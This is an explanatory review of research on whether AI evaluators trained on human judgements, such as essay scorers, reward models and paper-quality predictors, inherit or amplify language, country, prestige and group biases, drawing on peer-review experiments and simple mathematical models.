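# Do AI systems trained to imitate human evaluations inherit cultural and linguistic bias?

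## How models learn from human evaluations, and what counts as inherited bias

Many AI systems now grade, rank or filter things that only people used to judge, such as student essays, online comments, job applications, chatbot answers and research papers. Developers often build these systems by training a model to predict judgements that people have already made, which produces a *learned evaluator*. Human judgements of quality can favour some languages, countries, dialects or academic fields for reasons unrelated to quality. A model trained to predict those judgements may therefore copy these preferences, strengthen them, weaken them or replace them with others.

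Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a scorer built by training Gemma 3, Google's openly available language model, on 480 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Each training example contained the official marking scheme, the essay question, the essay and the mark that human examiners had given, which the model learned to predict. The examples included no reasons for the marks. Gayed then ran the scorer on 12,100 other TOEFL essays, 1,100 from speakers of each of eleven first languages. The public data include only a broad human rating of low, medium or high for these essays, and the scorer's marks fell in the same band as the human rating 78% of the time.

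Within each band, however, the scorer's marks differed by language background. Speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored higher on average than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On a scale from 0 to 5, the European group led by 0.21 points among essays rated low, 0.33 among those rated medium and 0.30 among those rated high. Of the essays that human examiners had rated low, the scorer raised 51% of the European group's to medium, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

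The model may have learned a prejudice from the examiners, but the data are also consistent with other explanations. The bands are wide, so German speakers in the high band may write better English than Japanese speakers in the same band. The model may also respond to features of the writing that the examiners ignored, such as sentence patterns carried over from a first language. Gayed ruled out the number of training essays from each language as an explanation, because Korean and Spanish speakers contributed almost equal numbers (56 and 52), yet the model marked the Korean group down and the Spanish group up.

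In the same data, the scorer gave the most generous marks to the groups that human examiners usually rate highly. German and Hindi speakers had the largest shares of high-rated essays (61% and 58%) and were among the three groups it favoured most, while Japanese speakers had the smallest share (17%) and were among the two it marked down most. This pattern is equally consistent with a real difference in writing within the bands and with a model that detects a writer's language group and moves each mark towards the group's average. Separating these explanations would require changing the examiners' marks and retraining the scorer, which Gayed did not do.

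### Scores, choices and institutional outcomes

The human judgement attached to a training example is its *label*. For an essay, the label might be an examiner's score. The model predicts the score for each of many essays, and the training procedure adjusts the model slightly each time to reduce the gap between its prediction and the examiner's score. The procedure doesn't separate the part of a score that reflects the essay's quality from the part that reflects the examiner's tastes. If examiners regularly take off half a point for some harmless habit of phrasing, a model that does the same will predict their scores more accurately.

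Other labels record a choice between two items. They are the usual training material for *reward models*, whose scores developers then use to train chatbots. An annotator reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Since a choice does not put a number on either answer, training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard one, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, r, gives:

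P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Under this formula, the probability that an annotator prefers A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. Equal scores give A a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, two points 88% and three points 95%. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another. Training adjusts the model so that the formula gives the annotators' choices the highest possible probability.

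Suppose annotators compare pairs of equally good answers, one in standard English and one in another dialect, and pick the standard version 73% of the time. The scores that best fit their choices put the standard version about one point ahead. The formula has no term for why an annotator chose an answer, so a preference for a dialect affects the scores in the same way as a preference for a correct answer. It would help to know who the annotators were, but Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rejected Dialects* that there is little public information about who labels most preference data.

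Finally, a label can be an institutional outcome, which an organisation or profession produced for its own purposes. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) labelled research by the prestige tier of the journal that published it. They treat the tier as a proxy for a field's evaluation, not as true quality. Outcomes can also be turned into choices between two items. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) paired papers from the same field and year and labelled the one with significantly more citations as the better. This matching avoids comparing papers from fields that cite little with papers from fields that cite a lot.

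Institutional outcomes are plentiful, and Tong and colleagues obtained more than 720,000 pairs. But each outcome combines the decisions of many people. The tier of the journal that publishes a paper depends on where its authors submitted it as well as on what the reviewers and editors thought. A bias in any of these decisions ends up in the label, and we can't tell from the label alone which decision it came from.

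### Evaluators without task-specific training

A developer can also skip the labels and ask a general language model to judge the items. The request contains instructions and the items to compare. One influential template, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces, includes instructions to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants that wrote them. A model used this way is called a *prompted evaluator*.

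A prompted evaluator may have learned from human judgments during training, but it has not learned from the marks or choices collected for its task. Its training text may include book reviews, university rankings and complaints about grammar, and its training as a chatbot may have used human choices between answers. If a prompted essay scorer and a panel of examiners share a bias, both may have absorbed it from the same culture, but the panel's marks did not cause the scorer's bias.

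The distinction can blur in practice because a general model's training data may happen to include the relevant material. For this reason, Gong and colleagues tested their models only on articles published after June 2025, though they still could not verify what the commercial models had been trained on. On 120 research ideas in management, each belonging to one of four tiers, their best model trained on journal tiers identified the right tier 59.2% of the time. Eleven prompted models averaged 31.1%, where guessing would give 25%. The trained model evidently learned something from the labels that general training had not provided. The accuracy figures alone cannot show whether it learned to recognize good ideas or to predict what prestigious journals tend to publish.

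### Bias and real difference

A gap between two groups' marks is a bias only if it is larger than the groups' real difference in what the marks are supposed to measure. Test designers call the skill that a test should measure the *construct*. ETS's *Guidelines for the Assessment of English Language Learners* (Pitoniak, Young and colleagues, 2009) describes the main threat to fair testing of these students as *construct-irrelevant variance*, which means differences in scores that come from something other than the construct.

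English proficiency is the clearest example. Writers who are still learning English often leave out articles, choose the wrong preposition or make mistakes in verb agreement. Examiners should mark these errors in a test of English writing, so lower marks for them reflect a real difference in the skill being tested. In a history essay marked for the clarity of its argument, a missing "the" should not lower the mark as long as the reader can follow the reasoning. Pitoniak and colleagues therefore advise raters to consider such errors in tests of English writing and overlook them in tests of academic content.

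The case is harder when errors make an argument less clear, or when a history department decides that its students must write good English. The ETS guidelines treat including English in the construct for a subject such as mathematics or science as neither right nor wrong, provided that the test designers state it explicitly. Many of the labels that AI developers use come with no such statement. For instance, nobody has specified how far a journal's tier is meant to reward polished English.

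### Inherited, amplified and new biases

*Label bias* is a systematic difference, linked to language, country, field or group, between the labels and the quality they are meant to measure. An examiner who is harsh one day and generous the next adds noise to the labels, but this isn't label bias because it doesn't consistently favour anyone. A model's bias is *inherited* when the same bias in its training labels caused it.

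Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, added label bias to a dataset themselves, so they knew exactly how large it was. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, which ran from 4 to 20, as correct. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average amount that they varied from 0 to 2.5 points, and trained models to predict the altered scores from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. The researchers left gender out of the inputs, but this made little difference because a separate model could recover an applicant's gender from the embeddings almost perfectly.

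They measured the models' bias with a *swap experiment*, a test that holds the content fixed and changes one cue. A language model rewrote each application in a male and a female version, altering names, pronouns, titles and similar details, and the researchers compared the two scores. Their mathematical analysis predicts the outcome:

bias with altered labels = bias with original labels + 2b × s

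The altered labels give men b extra points and take b from women, which adds a gap of 2b. The quantity s, which Isley and colleagues put at 0.91, is the amount by which the rewriting changes the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. At b = 1 the added gap is two points, and by the formula about 1.8 of those points should reappear in the model's scores. The measured bias broadly followed this prediction. If the embeddings had contained no trace of gender, s would have been zero and the model would not have picked up the added bias.

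*Amplification* means that a model shows a larger bias than its labels, either in its scores or in the selections people make from them. A cut-off can turn a difference in average scores into near-total exclusion, even without amplification. When Isley and colleagues used the model's scores to admit the top 20% of applicants, the share of women fell to almost zero at b = 2.5. They compared this with admission by the original scores, but admission by the altered scores would presumably also have excluded nearly all women, given an added gap of five points. The result therefore does not show that the model enlarged the bias in its labels.

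A model can also have a bias that its labels lack. With b set to zero, the same type of model rated the male version of an application 0.64 points below the female version, with a wide margin of error (±0.56). The officers' own scores showed no significant gender gap after the researchers adjusted for applicants' qualifications. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings did not capture some relevant qualifications that correlate with gender, and that the model used signs of gender in their place.

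They apply the same reasoning to an Amazon hiring tool that penalised CVs containing the word "women's". The usual explanation is that the tool learned from biased hiring decisions, but missing information about the candidates could have produced the same penalty.

Bias can also come from the *base model*, the language model from which developers build an evaluator. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer had trained on the same human choices. When asked to score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model based on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the model based on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom". The human choices can't explain this difference, because they were the same for both models. In the researchers' own training runs,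 the gap narrowed as they added more human choices, but the two models came close together only with roughly 100,000 or more. This bias concerns values rather than language or nationality, but a base model could pass on a preference for a dialect in the same way.

Models can also weaken a human habit, such as giving longer essays higher marks, on one set of essays and strengthen it on another. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compared marks with essay length. On ASAP 2.0, a collection of school essays, the correlation was 0.71 for human raters and 0.47 for Llama 3.1. On another collection, ELLIPSE, the model's marks followed length more closely than the human marks did.

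### What a study must show

To establish inheritance, a study has to show that the labels are biased, that the model has the same bias, and that the model's bias changes when the labels change.

Showing that labels are biased requires evidence from outside the labels, either an independent measure of quality or a swap experiment on the human judges. Agreement between judges is not enough. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), a framework for checking automated marking, recommends comparing human raters' agreement within each subgroup with their agreement overall. This can reveal groups whose work the raters find hard to mark, but it can miss a prejudice the raters share, because they will still agree with each other.

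The model's bias must then match the evaluators' bias in direction, affected group and type of material. Even then, the match is only a correlation. Mire and colleagues found that most of the reward models they tested were worse at predicting human choices when the text was in African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. The annotators may have undervalued this variety, or the base models may have been trained on too little of it, and the test does not distinguish between these explanations.

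The most direct evidence comes from changing the labels and retraining the model while keeping the texts, base model and training procedure the same. When Isley and colleagues did this, the model's bias changed with the labels. This proves that such a model can inherit a bias, but the bias was artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often deployed evaluators have inherited a real one.

Successfully removing a bias is weaker evidence about where it came from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined stylistic biases in reward models, found related patterns in the training data, and reduced the biases through further training on specially constructed comparisons. But training on new comparisons can also reduce a bias that came from the base model, as the shrinking gap between the Llama and Gemma models illustrates.

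Most studies supply only one or two of these pieces of evidence. Research on human judges can show that labels are biased without involving a model, and researchers who test finished models often have no access to the labels. Inheritance is more plausible when the judges and the model are biased against the same group. But the judges and the text used to train the base model often come from the same society, so the model could have learned the prejudice from that text instead of from the judges' labels.

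## Language, country and field biases in human judgement

In peer review, researchers read a manuscript and recommend whether a journal or conference should publish it. Their recommendations influence the journal tiers and citation counts that some developers use as labels. In several experiments, researchers have changed a work's country, author or wording and measured how its ratings changed. Famous authors gain the most, while an author's country and non-standard English have smaller or less certain effects.

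### An author's country

Journals accept more articles from rich English-speaking countries, but Smith (2017) points out in *Strong evidence of bias against research from low income countries* that research from those countries may be better. An experiment that changes only an article's stated country of origin can separate bias from a difference in quality.

Harris and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment with 347 clinicians in England, which Skopec, Issa and colleagues (2020) describe in *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*. Each clinician rated four published abstracts, on subjects such as tuberculosis treatment and methadone, and rated them again four weeks later. The researchers gave the abstracts fictional affiliations and, between the two rounds, secretly switched each affiliation from a rich country to a poor one, or the reverse. Because each clinician rated the same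 text under both kinds of affiliation, neither the quality of the research nor the strictness of the rater can explain a consistent difference in the ratings.

On a scale from 0 to 100, a rich-country affiliation raised ratings of an abstract's relevance to the clinician's practice by 4.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 5.8) and willingness to recommend it to a colleague by about 3 points (1.8 to 4.3). A clinician in England could reasonably expect a study from a low-income country, with different patients and hospitals, to be less relevant to English practice. Ratings of the strength of the evidence, which shouldn't depend on the authors' country, rose by only 1.4 points, and the interval (-0.1 to 2.8) includes zero.

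In the largest experiment of this kind, reported in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) found almost no bias by country or university status. They asked 4,147 scientists in six fields, from astronomy to political science, to rate an abstract from their own field. Everyone in a field read the same text, but its listed authors appeared to work at a high-status US university, a lower-status US university or a lower-status university in another country. Average ratings, on a scale from 4 to 20, barely differed. The 99% confidence intervals excluded gaps of more than about 0.3 points, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Two of the 36 comparisons within fields were statistically significant, about as many as expected by chance, and one of those favoured the lower-status university.

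This is good evidence against a large bias in how scientists rate an abstract they have been asked to read. Nielsen and colleagues note that their participants had nothing at stake, and that scientists may ignore work from obscure universities without reading it. They add that even small effects could matter if they accumulate over a career.

### Famous authors and prestigious institutions

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, arranged for a finance journal to send one manuscript to many reviewers under different author names. Its two real authors were a Nobel laureate in economics (Vernon L. Smith) and an early-career researcher (Sabiou Inoua) at the same institute, so the affiliation stayed constant. The journal invited more than 3,300 researchers and received 534 reports. The main comparison uses the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations named no author, so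 the name could not have influenced who agreed to review. The manuscripts sent to these reviewers showed the laureate's name, the junior researcher's name or no name.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Early-career researcher | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

These effects are far larger than those in the studies of country, but they come from a single paper and a single pair of authors, and few authors are as famous as a Nobel laureate. Some reviewers may also have taken the junior researcher's name as a sign of ethnicity or national origin, and the experiment can't separate that reaction from a reaction to the researcher's obscurity.

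The penalty for the junior researcher may also be smaller in ordinary reviewing. When the invitation named the junior researcher, the people who agreed to review were more lenient than those who had agreed without seeing a name. Once Huber and colleagues included this self-selection, the junior researcher's results no longer differed significantly from those of the anonymous version, but the laureate's advantage remained. Labels from journals that name authors in their invitations may therefore favour famous authors more reliably than they penalise unknown ones.

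Evidence about institutions comes from a computing conference. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, assigned four reviewers to each of 500 submissions. Two reviewers could see the authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review) and two could not (double-blind review). The researchers then modelled the chance that a reviewer who saw the names would recommend acceptance:

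log-odds of a positive review = a + b × quality + c × prestige

The odds are the chance of a positive review divided by the chance of a negative one. If c is above zero, prestigious authors receive more positive reviews than others with equally good papers. Tomkins and colleagues estimated that the odds were 1.58 times as high for papers from a top-50 university, 1.63 times for papers by a famous author and 2.10 times for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook. If an ordinary paper had a 20% chance of a positive review, a paper of the same quality would have a 28% chance with a top-50 university's name on it and a 34% chance with the name of one of those companies. Papers from the United States had no detectable advantage (odds ratio 1.01, interval 0.66 to 1.55).

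Nobody can observe a paper's true quality, so the researchers estimated it with the average score from the two reviewers who hadn't seen the names. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) showed that this substitution can make a test find a bias where none exists. Pairs of these reviewers agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.38, which means that nearly half of the variation in their average score is noise. If top universities do submit better papers, the score captures only part of their advantage, and the rest shows up in the model as an effect of the university's name. In the admissions study from the previous section, Isley and colleagues suspected that a model was similarly using signs of gender in place of qualifications missing from its data.

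Stelmakh and colleagues simulated reviewers who had no bias. The statistical test should have produced false positives at most 5% of the time, but under some conditions it did so half the time or more, and larger samples made the problem worse. They don't argue that the conference's reviewers were unbiased. Their own test compares the two groups' decisions directly, without estimating each paper's true quality.

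They also criticised the way the conference matched reviewers to papers. Reviewers first bid for the papers they wanted to review. Those who could see authors' names bid for fewer papers (19.9 on average, against 24.9) and favoured papers from top universities and companies. The two groups may therefore have differed in expertise or interests as well as in what they knew about the authors. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

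Older experiments also had mixed results. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, an earlier version of their paper, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) summarise a 1991 study by Rebecca Blank that randomly assigned 1,498 economics papers to single-blind or double-blind review. Authors at the highest- and lowest-ranked institutions did about equally well under both systems. Authors at mid-ranked institutions and foreign authors did better when reviewers could see their names. A simple bias against foreigners would have had the opposite effect on foreign authors.

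Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and obscure institutions. Nine went through full review without anyone recognising them, and the journals rejected eight of those. The experimenters did not resubmit any papers under the original names, so inconsistent reviewing could account for many of the rejections. When a machine-learning conference put some of its submissions through two separate committees, the results implied that a second committee would accept only 38% to 64% of the papers that the first had chosen.

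A model could learn this bias even if authors' names were hidden from it. The same earlier version of the paper cites work by Hill and Provost in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers 40% to 50% of the time, and 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. A model trained on scores from reviewers who knew who the authors were could use the same clues to predict which papers received the bonus.

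### Prestige as information about quality

A reviewer might argue that authors' names are worth considering because they carry information. Reviewers don't have time to check everything, and a researcher with a record of careful work has probably been careful again. Tomkins and colleagues accept that this information may improve reviewers' judgements overall, while putting equally good work by less prominent authors at a disadvantage.

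In experiments that hold the text fixed, such as those of Harris, Huber and Nielsen, prestigious authors cannot have received higher ratings because they wrote better papers. But a name might still indicate things that the text does not show, such as how carefully the authors collected their data. A reviewer who raised a famous author's score could then be more accurate on average.

Some of Huber and colleagues' results are hard to explain in this way. The laureate's name also raised ratings of the manuscript's organisation and of its figures and tables, which reviewers could judge without relying on the author's reputation. Huber and colleagues compare this to the *halo effect*, in which a good first impression raises ratings of unrelated qualities.

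*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of 530 conference submissions by reviewers who could see authors' names and reviewers who couldn't. Reviewers who saw names favoured senior coauthors and gave lower ratings to Asian first authors than to White ones. Their ratings were no better than the blinded reviewers' at predicting which work would eventually be published. Publication is an imperfect measure of quality because journals may also favour prominent authors, but that would have made the unblinded ratings look more accurate, and they still had no clear advantage. The ratings were noisy, with only 40% overlap between the two groups' top-rated submissions, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from seeing names.

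Whether a prestige bonus counts as label bias also depends on what the label is supposed to measure. If a score should reflect the merit of one manuscript, extra points for the author's reputation are an error even when reputation predicts merit on average, but some weight on the author's record may be legitimate if the score is meant to predict how a research project will turn out.

### Non-standard English and suspected AI wording

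Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, tested whether reviewers mark down good research for its English. They planned to use four abstracts about language and communication, each in a standard and a non-standard English version with the same scientific content. To make the non-standard versions, they had the text translated into Chinese and back, then edited it to keep it understandable but include features such as unexpected articles and verb tenses. Participants rated the scientific quality of each abstract on a five-point scale, so errors that left the meaning clear should not have affected their answers.

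In the planned analysis, abstracts in non-standard English received lower ratings, and the difference was just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048). But only 53 people rated any abstracts, and only 37 rated all four. Because of a survey error, half of the participants saw every abstract in standard English, and only two of the four abstracts appeared in both versions. One of those two received clearly lower ratings in non-standard English and the other did not. When the researchers analysed only the participants who had finished, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.18). They also did not check whether readers understood both versions equally well.

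Politzer-Ahles and colleagues call the results of their experiment statistically inconclusive. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues later cited it in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* as evidence that non-native-like English receives lower ratings, without mentioning this uncertainty.

A much larger, observational study, *You Cannot Sound Like GPT* (Lepp and Smith, 2025), analysed how reviewers criticised the clarity of papers' writing in almost 80,000 reviews from ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. It found a significant bias against authors from institutions in countries where English is less widely spoken. Because the authors wrote different papers, some of the difference in criticism could reflect real differences in clarity.

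Lepp and Smith found that the gap changed only slightly once authors could use ChatGPT to correct their grammar, which suggests that awkward grammar was not the whole cause. Some authors may not have used the tool, and corrected grammar does not fix a badly organised argument, but interviews with 14 conference participants suggested another reason. In Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025), Lepp explained that reviewers had begun to treat words common in AI-generated text, such as "delve", as a sign that the authors came from a non-English-speaking country. Some reviewers also used a paper's language to judge the quality of its science.

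Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common this reaction is. If it is widespread, the same group of writers can face bias over different features of their writing as time passes. A model trained on older reviews might learn to penalise missing articles, while one trained on recent reviews might learn to penalise the word "delve". Annotators make a similar mistake when they label text as toxic because they read features of a dialect as signs of hostility.

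### The language a paper studies

Reviewers can also react to the language a paper is about. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) studied this in natural language processing, the field that develops software for handling human language. Specialists with access to the full papers first labelled 529 review comments to form a dataset called LOBSTER. A comment counted as negatively biased if it devalued a paper because of its language or treated another language, often English, as the required standard. Asking for tests on Japanese in a paper about Korean would count, unless the paper claimed its method worked across languages.

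The researchers then prompted Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for such comments in 15,645 reviews. It flagged 14.8% of reviews of papers about a single language other than English, compared with 0.4% for papers about English. These totals include unearned praise, such as praising a paper just because it studies a neglected language. For negative comments alone, the figures were 10.5% and about 0.35%, a thirtyfold difference.

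Gemini's mistakes may have widened this gap. It was given only the title, abstract and comment, so it could miss a broad claim in the body of a paper that made a reviewer's request fair. Such requests are more common for papers about other languages. But it wrongly flagged only about 4% of the fair comments in the hand-labelled set, even though the researchers had deliberately included difficult cases, so its errors probably do not explain most of the gap.

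In 62% of the negative comments in the hand-labelled set, reviewers demanded evidence from more languages than the paper claimed to cover. In others, they dismissed the work's impact (16%), questioned the choice of language (12%) or named English as the missing standard (9%). The type of research may explain part of the pattern. Papers presenting new datasets received negative comments about three times as often as papers presenting new models (2.2% against 0.7%), and a dataset is usually tied to a particular language.

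Almost all the reviews were of accepted papers, and the researchers analysed comments, not scores. The study therefore cannot show how many papers were rejected partly because of these objections, or whether reviewers who made them also gave lower scores. A model trained to write reviews could learn the objections from the text, but one trained only on scores would learn the bias only if it had affected the scores.

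### Established and novel approaches

In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) used data from 49 journals, including *Cell* and a group of physics journals, to examine researchers' common complaint that peer review favours familiar ideas. They measured novelty and conventionality separately, so a manuscript could score high on both. Overall, neither was strongly associated with reviewers' recommendations. A relationship did appear in physics, where reviewers favoured papers that were both novel and conventional.

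By contrast, papers received more citations in their first year if they were more novel, and fewer if they were more conventional. A model trained on reviewers' recommendations could therefore learn to score novelty differently from one trained on citations, even if both used the same set of papers. Both results are correlations, since nobody showed reviewers the same idea presented as novel in one version and familiar in another.

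Novelty is also different from belonging to a minority school or using an unfashionable method, since a novel paper can use a field's dominant methods and an unpopular approach may be decades old. *The present and future of peer review* (2025), an overview of the research, lists topics and methods among reviewers' possible preferences. It also reports that manuscripts tend to receive more positive decisions when author and reviewer share a scientific lineage. Shared training could make reviewers partial to a familiar approach, or it could help them recognise good work of that kind. Expert scores for qualitative research would test more directly whether evaluators prefer some methods.

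A study of submitted manuscripts would also miss bias that arises before submission. If researchers who use a certain method expect top journals to reject their papers, they may submit them elsewhere, and the top journals will publish few papers that use the method even if their reviewers are impartial. A model trained on journal tiers would then have few top-tier examples of the method and could learn to rate such papers lower.

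## When theory predicts that a model copies, enlarges or removes bias

An AI model trained on biased judgements can end up with more or less bias than the people who made them. Simple mathematical models help to explain why. In them, the theorist sets the size of the bias and the true quality of each item, which nobody can observe in real data, and can then work out what a learned evaluator would do.

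### Biased labels and proxies for group

Suppose that people from two groups, A and B, submit work for scoring. Raters take b points off everything from group B, and each rating also contains some random noise:

label = quality - b (for group B only) + noise

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) similarly assumes that an unbiased truth exists and that a possibly biased person altered it to produce the labels.

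If a learned evaluator has plenty of data and learns to minimise its squared error, its best prediction for an item is the average label of all items with the same inputs. The noise averages out to zero, which leaves:

prediction = expected quality - b × probability of group B

Both the expected quality and the probability depend on the information in the inputs. If the inputs identify the group with certainty, the model reproduces the whole penalty. If they contain no information about the group, the model lowers everyone's score by the same amount, which doesn't change anyone's rank.

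Inputs often partly reveal a writer's group through proxies such as phrasing or choice of topic. Suppose raters take b off the work of group B, the two groups are equally large, and a habit of phrasing identifies a writer's group correctly 80% of the time. The model then takes 0.8b off work with the phrasing typical of group B and 0.2b off everything else. Members of group B lose 0.68b on average and members of group A lose 0.32b, so the model inherits 36% of the original gap. A member of group A who writes like group B loses 0.8b, although the raters took nothing off. In the admissions experiment by Isley and colleagues, the model reproduced most of the added gender bias because the text of an application revealed gender almost perfectly.

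Raters who mark anonymous work can react only to the work itself. A model that reads the same text therefore has access to everything that triggered their bias, and it can learn the full penalty they applied to a group even if nobody recorded who belonged to it.

### How removing noise enlarges the effect of a bias

In the same model, a bias of constant size can exclude more people. Suppose quality has the same distribution in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1. The bias b is 0.5, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 1. The groups are equally large, and the top 10% of all candidates win a place.

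| Basis for selection | Group A selected | Group B selected | A's share of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human rating per candidate | 13.0% | 7.0% | 65% |
| Model that sees quality and group | 14.2% | 5.8% | 71% |
| Model that sees quality and the 80% proxy | 11.6% | 8.4% | 58% |
| Model that sees quality only | 10.0% | 10.0% | 50% |

In the human ratings, quality and noise each have a variance of 1. These add up to 2, so ratings within each group have a standard deviation of about 1.41. Group B's average rating is 0.5 points lower than group A's, or 0.35 standard deviations. The cut-off that admits 10% of everyone is 1.59 points above group A's average. It admits 13.0% of group A and 7.0% of group B, so group A gets 65% of the places.

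The model given both quality and group averages out the noise, so its scores within each group have a standard deviation of only 1. The 0.5-point penalty is now half a standard deviation instead of about a third. The cut-off falls to 1.07, and group A's share rises to 71%. The model given only quality takes 0.25 points off every candidate's score, which is half of the penalty because half of the candidates belong to group B. The candidates stay in order of quality, and each group gets half of the places.

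By the definition used earlier, the model that sees quality and group amplifies the bias in its selections but not in its scores. For example, when candidates are selected on a single human rating, 39% of group A candidates whose quality is 1.3 standard deviations above average win a place. So do 21% of group B candidates of the same quality, because a lucky rating can make up for the penalty. The model selects all of these group A candidates and none of the group B candidates.

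The people the model selects also have a higher mean quality (1.70) than those selected by human ratings (1.22), so an organisation's results could improve while group B loses places.

All of this applies to human evaluators too. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, finds that averaging the scores of a panel of judges removes independent noise but leaves whatever bias the judges share. Twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, although their average contains just 29% as much noise as a single judge's score. In the worked example, a panel of twelve raters with the same bias would give group A 70% of the places, almost as many as the model does. Whether a model amplifies bias therefore depends partly on what it replaces, and it makes the largest difference when it replaces single, noisy ratings.

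Peer review is noisier than the example assumes. In the example, half of the variance in ratings within a group reflects quality, whereas Arbuzov uses an illustrative share of 0.34 for a single reviewer. At that level, group A would get about 63% of the places under human ratings and still get 71% under the model.

The example also assumes that every rater has the same bias. If half of the raters took a full point off candidates in group B and the others took off nothing, a model trained on all their ratings would take half a point off everyone in the group, including candidates who would have had a fair rater.

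Choices between two items work in a similar way. In the earlier example, annotators preferred standard English to an equally good answer in another dialect 73% of the time. If a developer trains a reward model on those choices and always picks the higher-scoring answer in each pair, the standard version wins every time. Similarly, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that a large dataset averages out annotators' moods and fatigue if these vary independently around a stable preference, but that a lasting shift in one direction remains and can enter the reward model. They propose tests for such shifts but have not measured any.

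A model can also amplify a bias when quality is harder to detect than group membership. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) introduced artificial biases of varying strength into an image-classification task. Amplification appeared mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the category the model had to predict.

The worked example gives a similar result if the model identifies the group perfectly but explains only half of the variance in quality. Its estimates of quality then vary less than quality itself, with a standard deviation of 0.71, while the penalty stays at 0.5. As a result, group A gets 78% of the places. Models that score text may often be in this position, because a few sentences can reveal a writer's dialect or first language, whereas the strength of an argument is hard to judge.

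### Learning from outcomes instead of judgements

Some models learn from what happened after a decision. A bank, for example, can train a model on whether borrowers repaid, but it knows this only for people who received a loan. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) showed that training on such outcomes can reverse the bias of the original decision-makers.

A small example shows how. Suppose that all applicants for a job look the same on paper, and that in both groups half would produce 8 units a day and half would produce 4. A manager can tell them apart in an interview, but the firm doesn't record the manager's impressions. The manager hires everyone from group A and only the stronger half of group B. The firm could train a model on these records in three ways:

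| What the model predicts | Training data | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | People hired | 6 | 8 |
| Whether the manager hires the person | All applicants | 100% | 50% |
| Output, counting people not hired as zero | All applicants | 6 | 4 |

The true average is 6 in both groups. A model trained on the output of the people hired favours group B, because the manager held that group to a higher bar and hired only its best applicants. A model trained on the manager's decisions copies the manager's bias. So does a model trained on data that counts rejected applicants as unproductive, because that data records each unfair rejection as a failure.

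Rambachan and Roth proved general versions of these results for police searches. In their model, officers search people who seem likely enough to be carrying contraband. Biased officers set a lower bar for African Americans, so they search more African Americans who are carrying nothing. The more biased the officers are, the lower the risk of carrying contraband that an algorithm trained on the search results estimates for African Americans. An algorithm trained to predict the officers' decisions instead predicts more searches of African Americans as the officers' bias increases.

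The reversal occurs only if the data contain outcomes for just the people selected, the judge holds one group to a different standard, and the judge uses relevant information that the data lack. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the outcome is recorded without bias, which would be false if officers planted evidence. If the algorithm is not given race and its other inputs only partly predict race, the gap between the groups can move in either direction.

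"Reversal" is a comparison between training on a more biased judge and training on a less biased one. It doesn't mean the resulting algorithm is fair or accurate. In the hiring example, the firm's model wrongly predicts that group B is more productive.

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theory with records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police stopped and sometimes searched pedestrians. The data cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. The researchers kept only stops that led to a search of an African American or non-Hispanic white pedestrian, so they knew in every case whether the officer found contraband. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object", as information that the officer had and the algorithm lacked.

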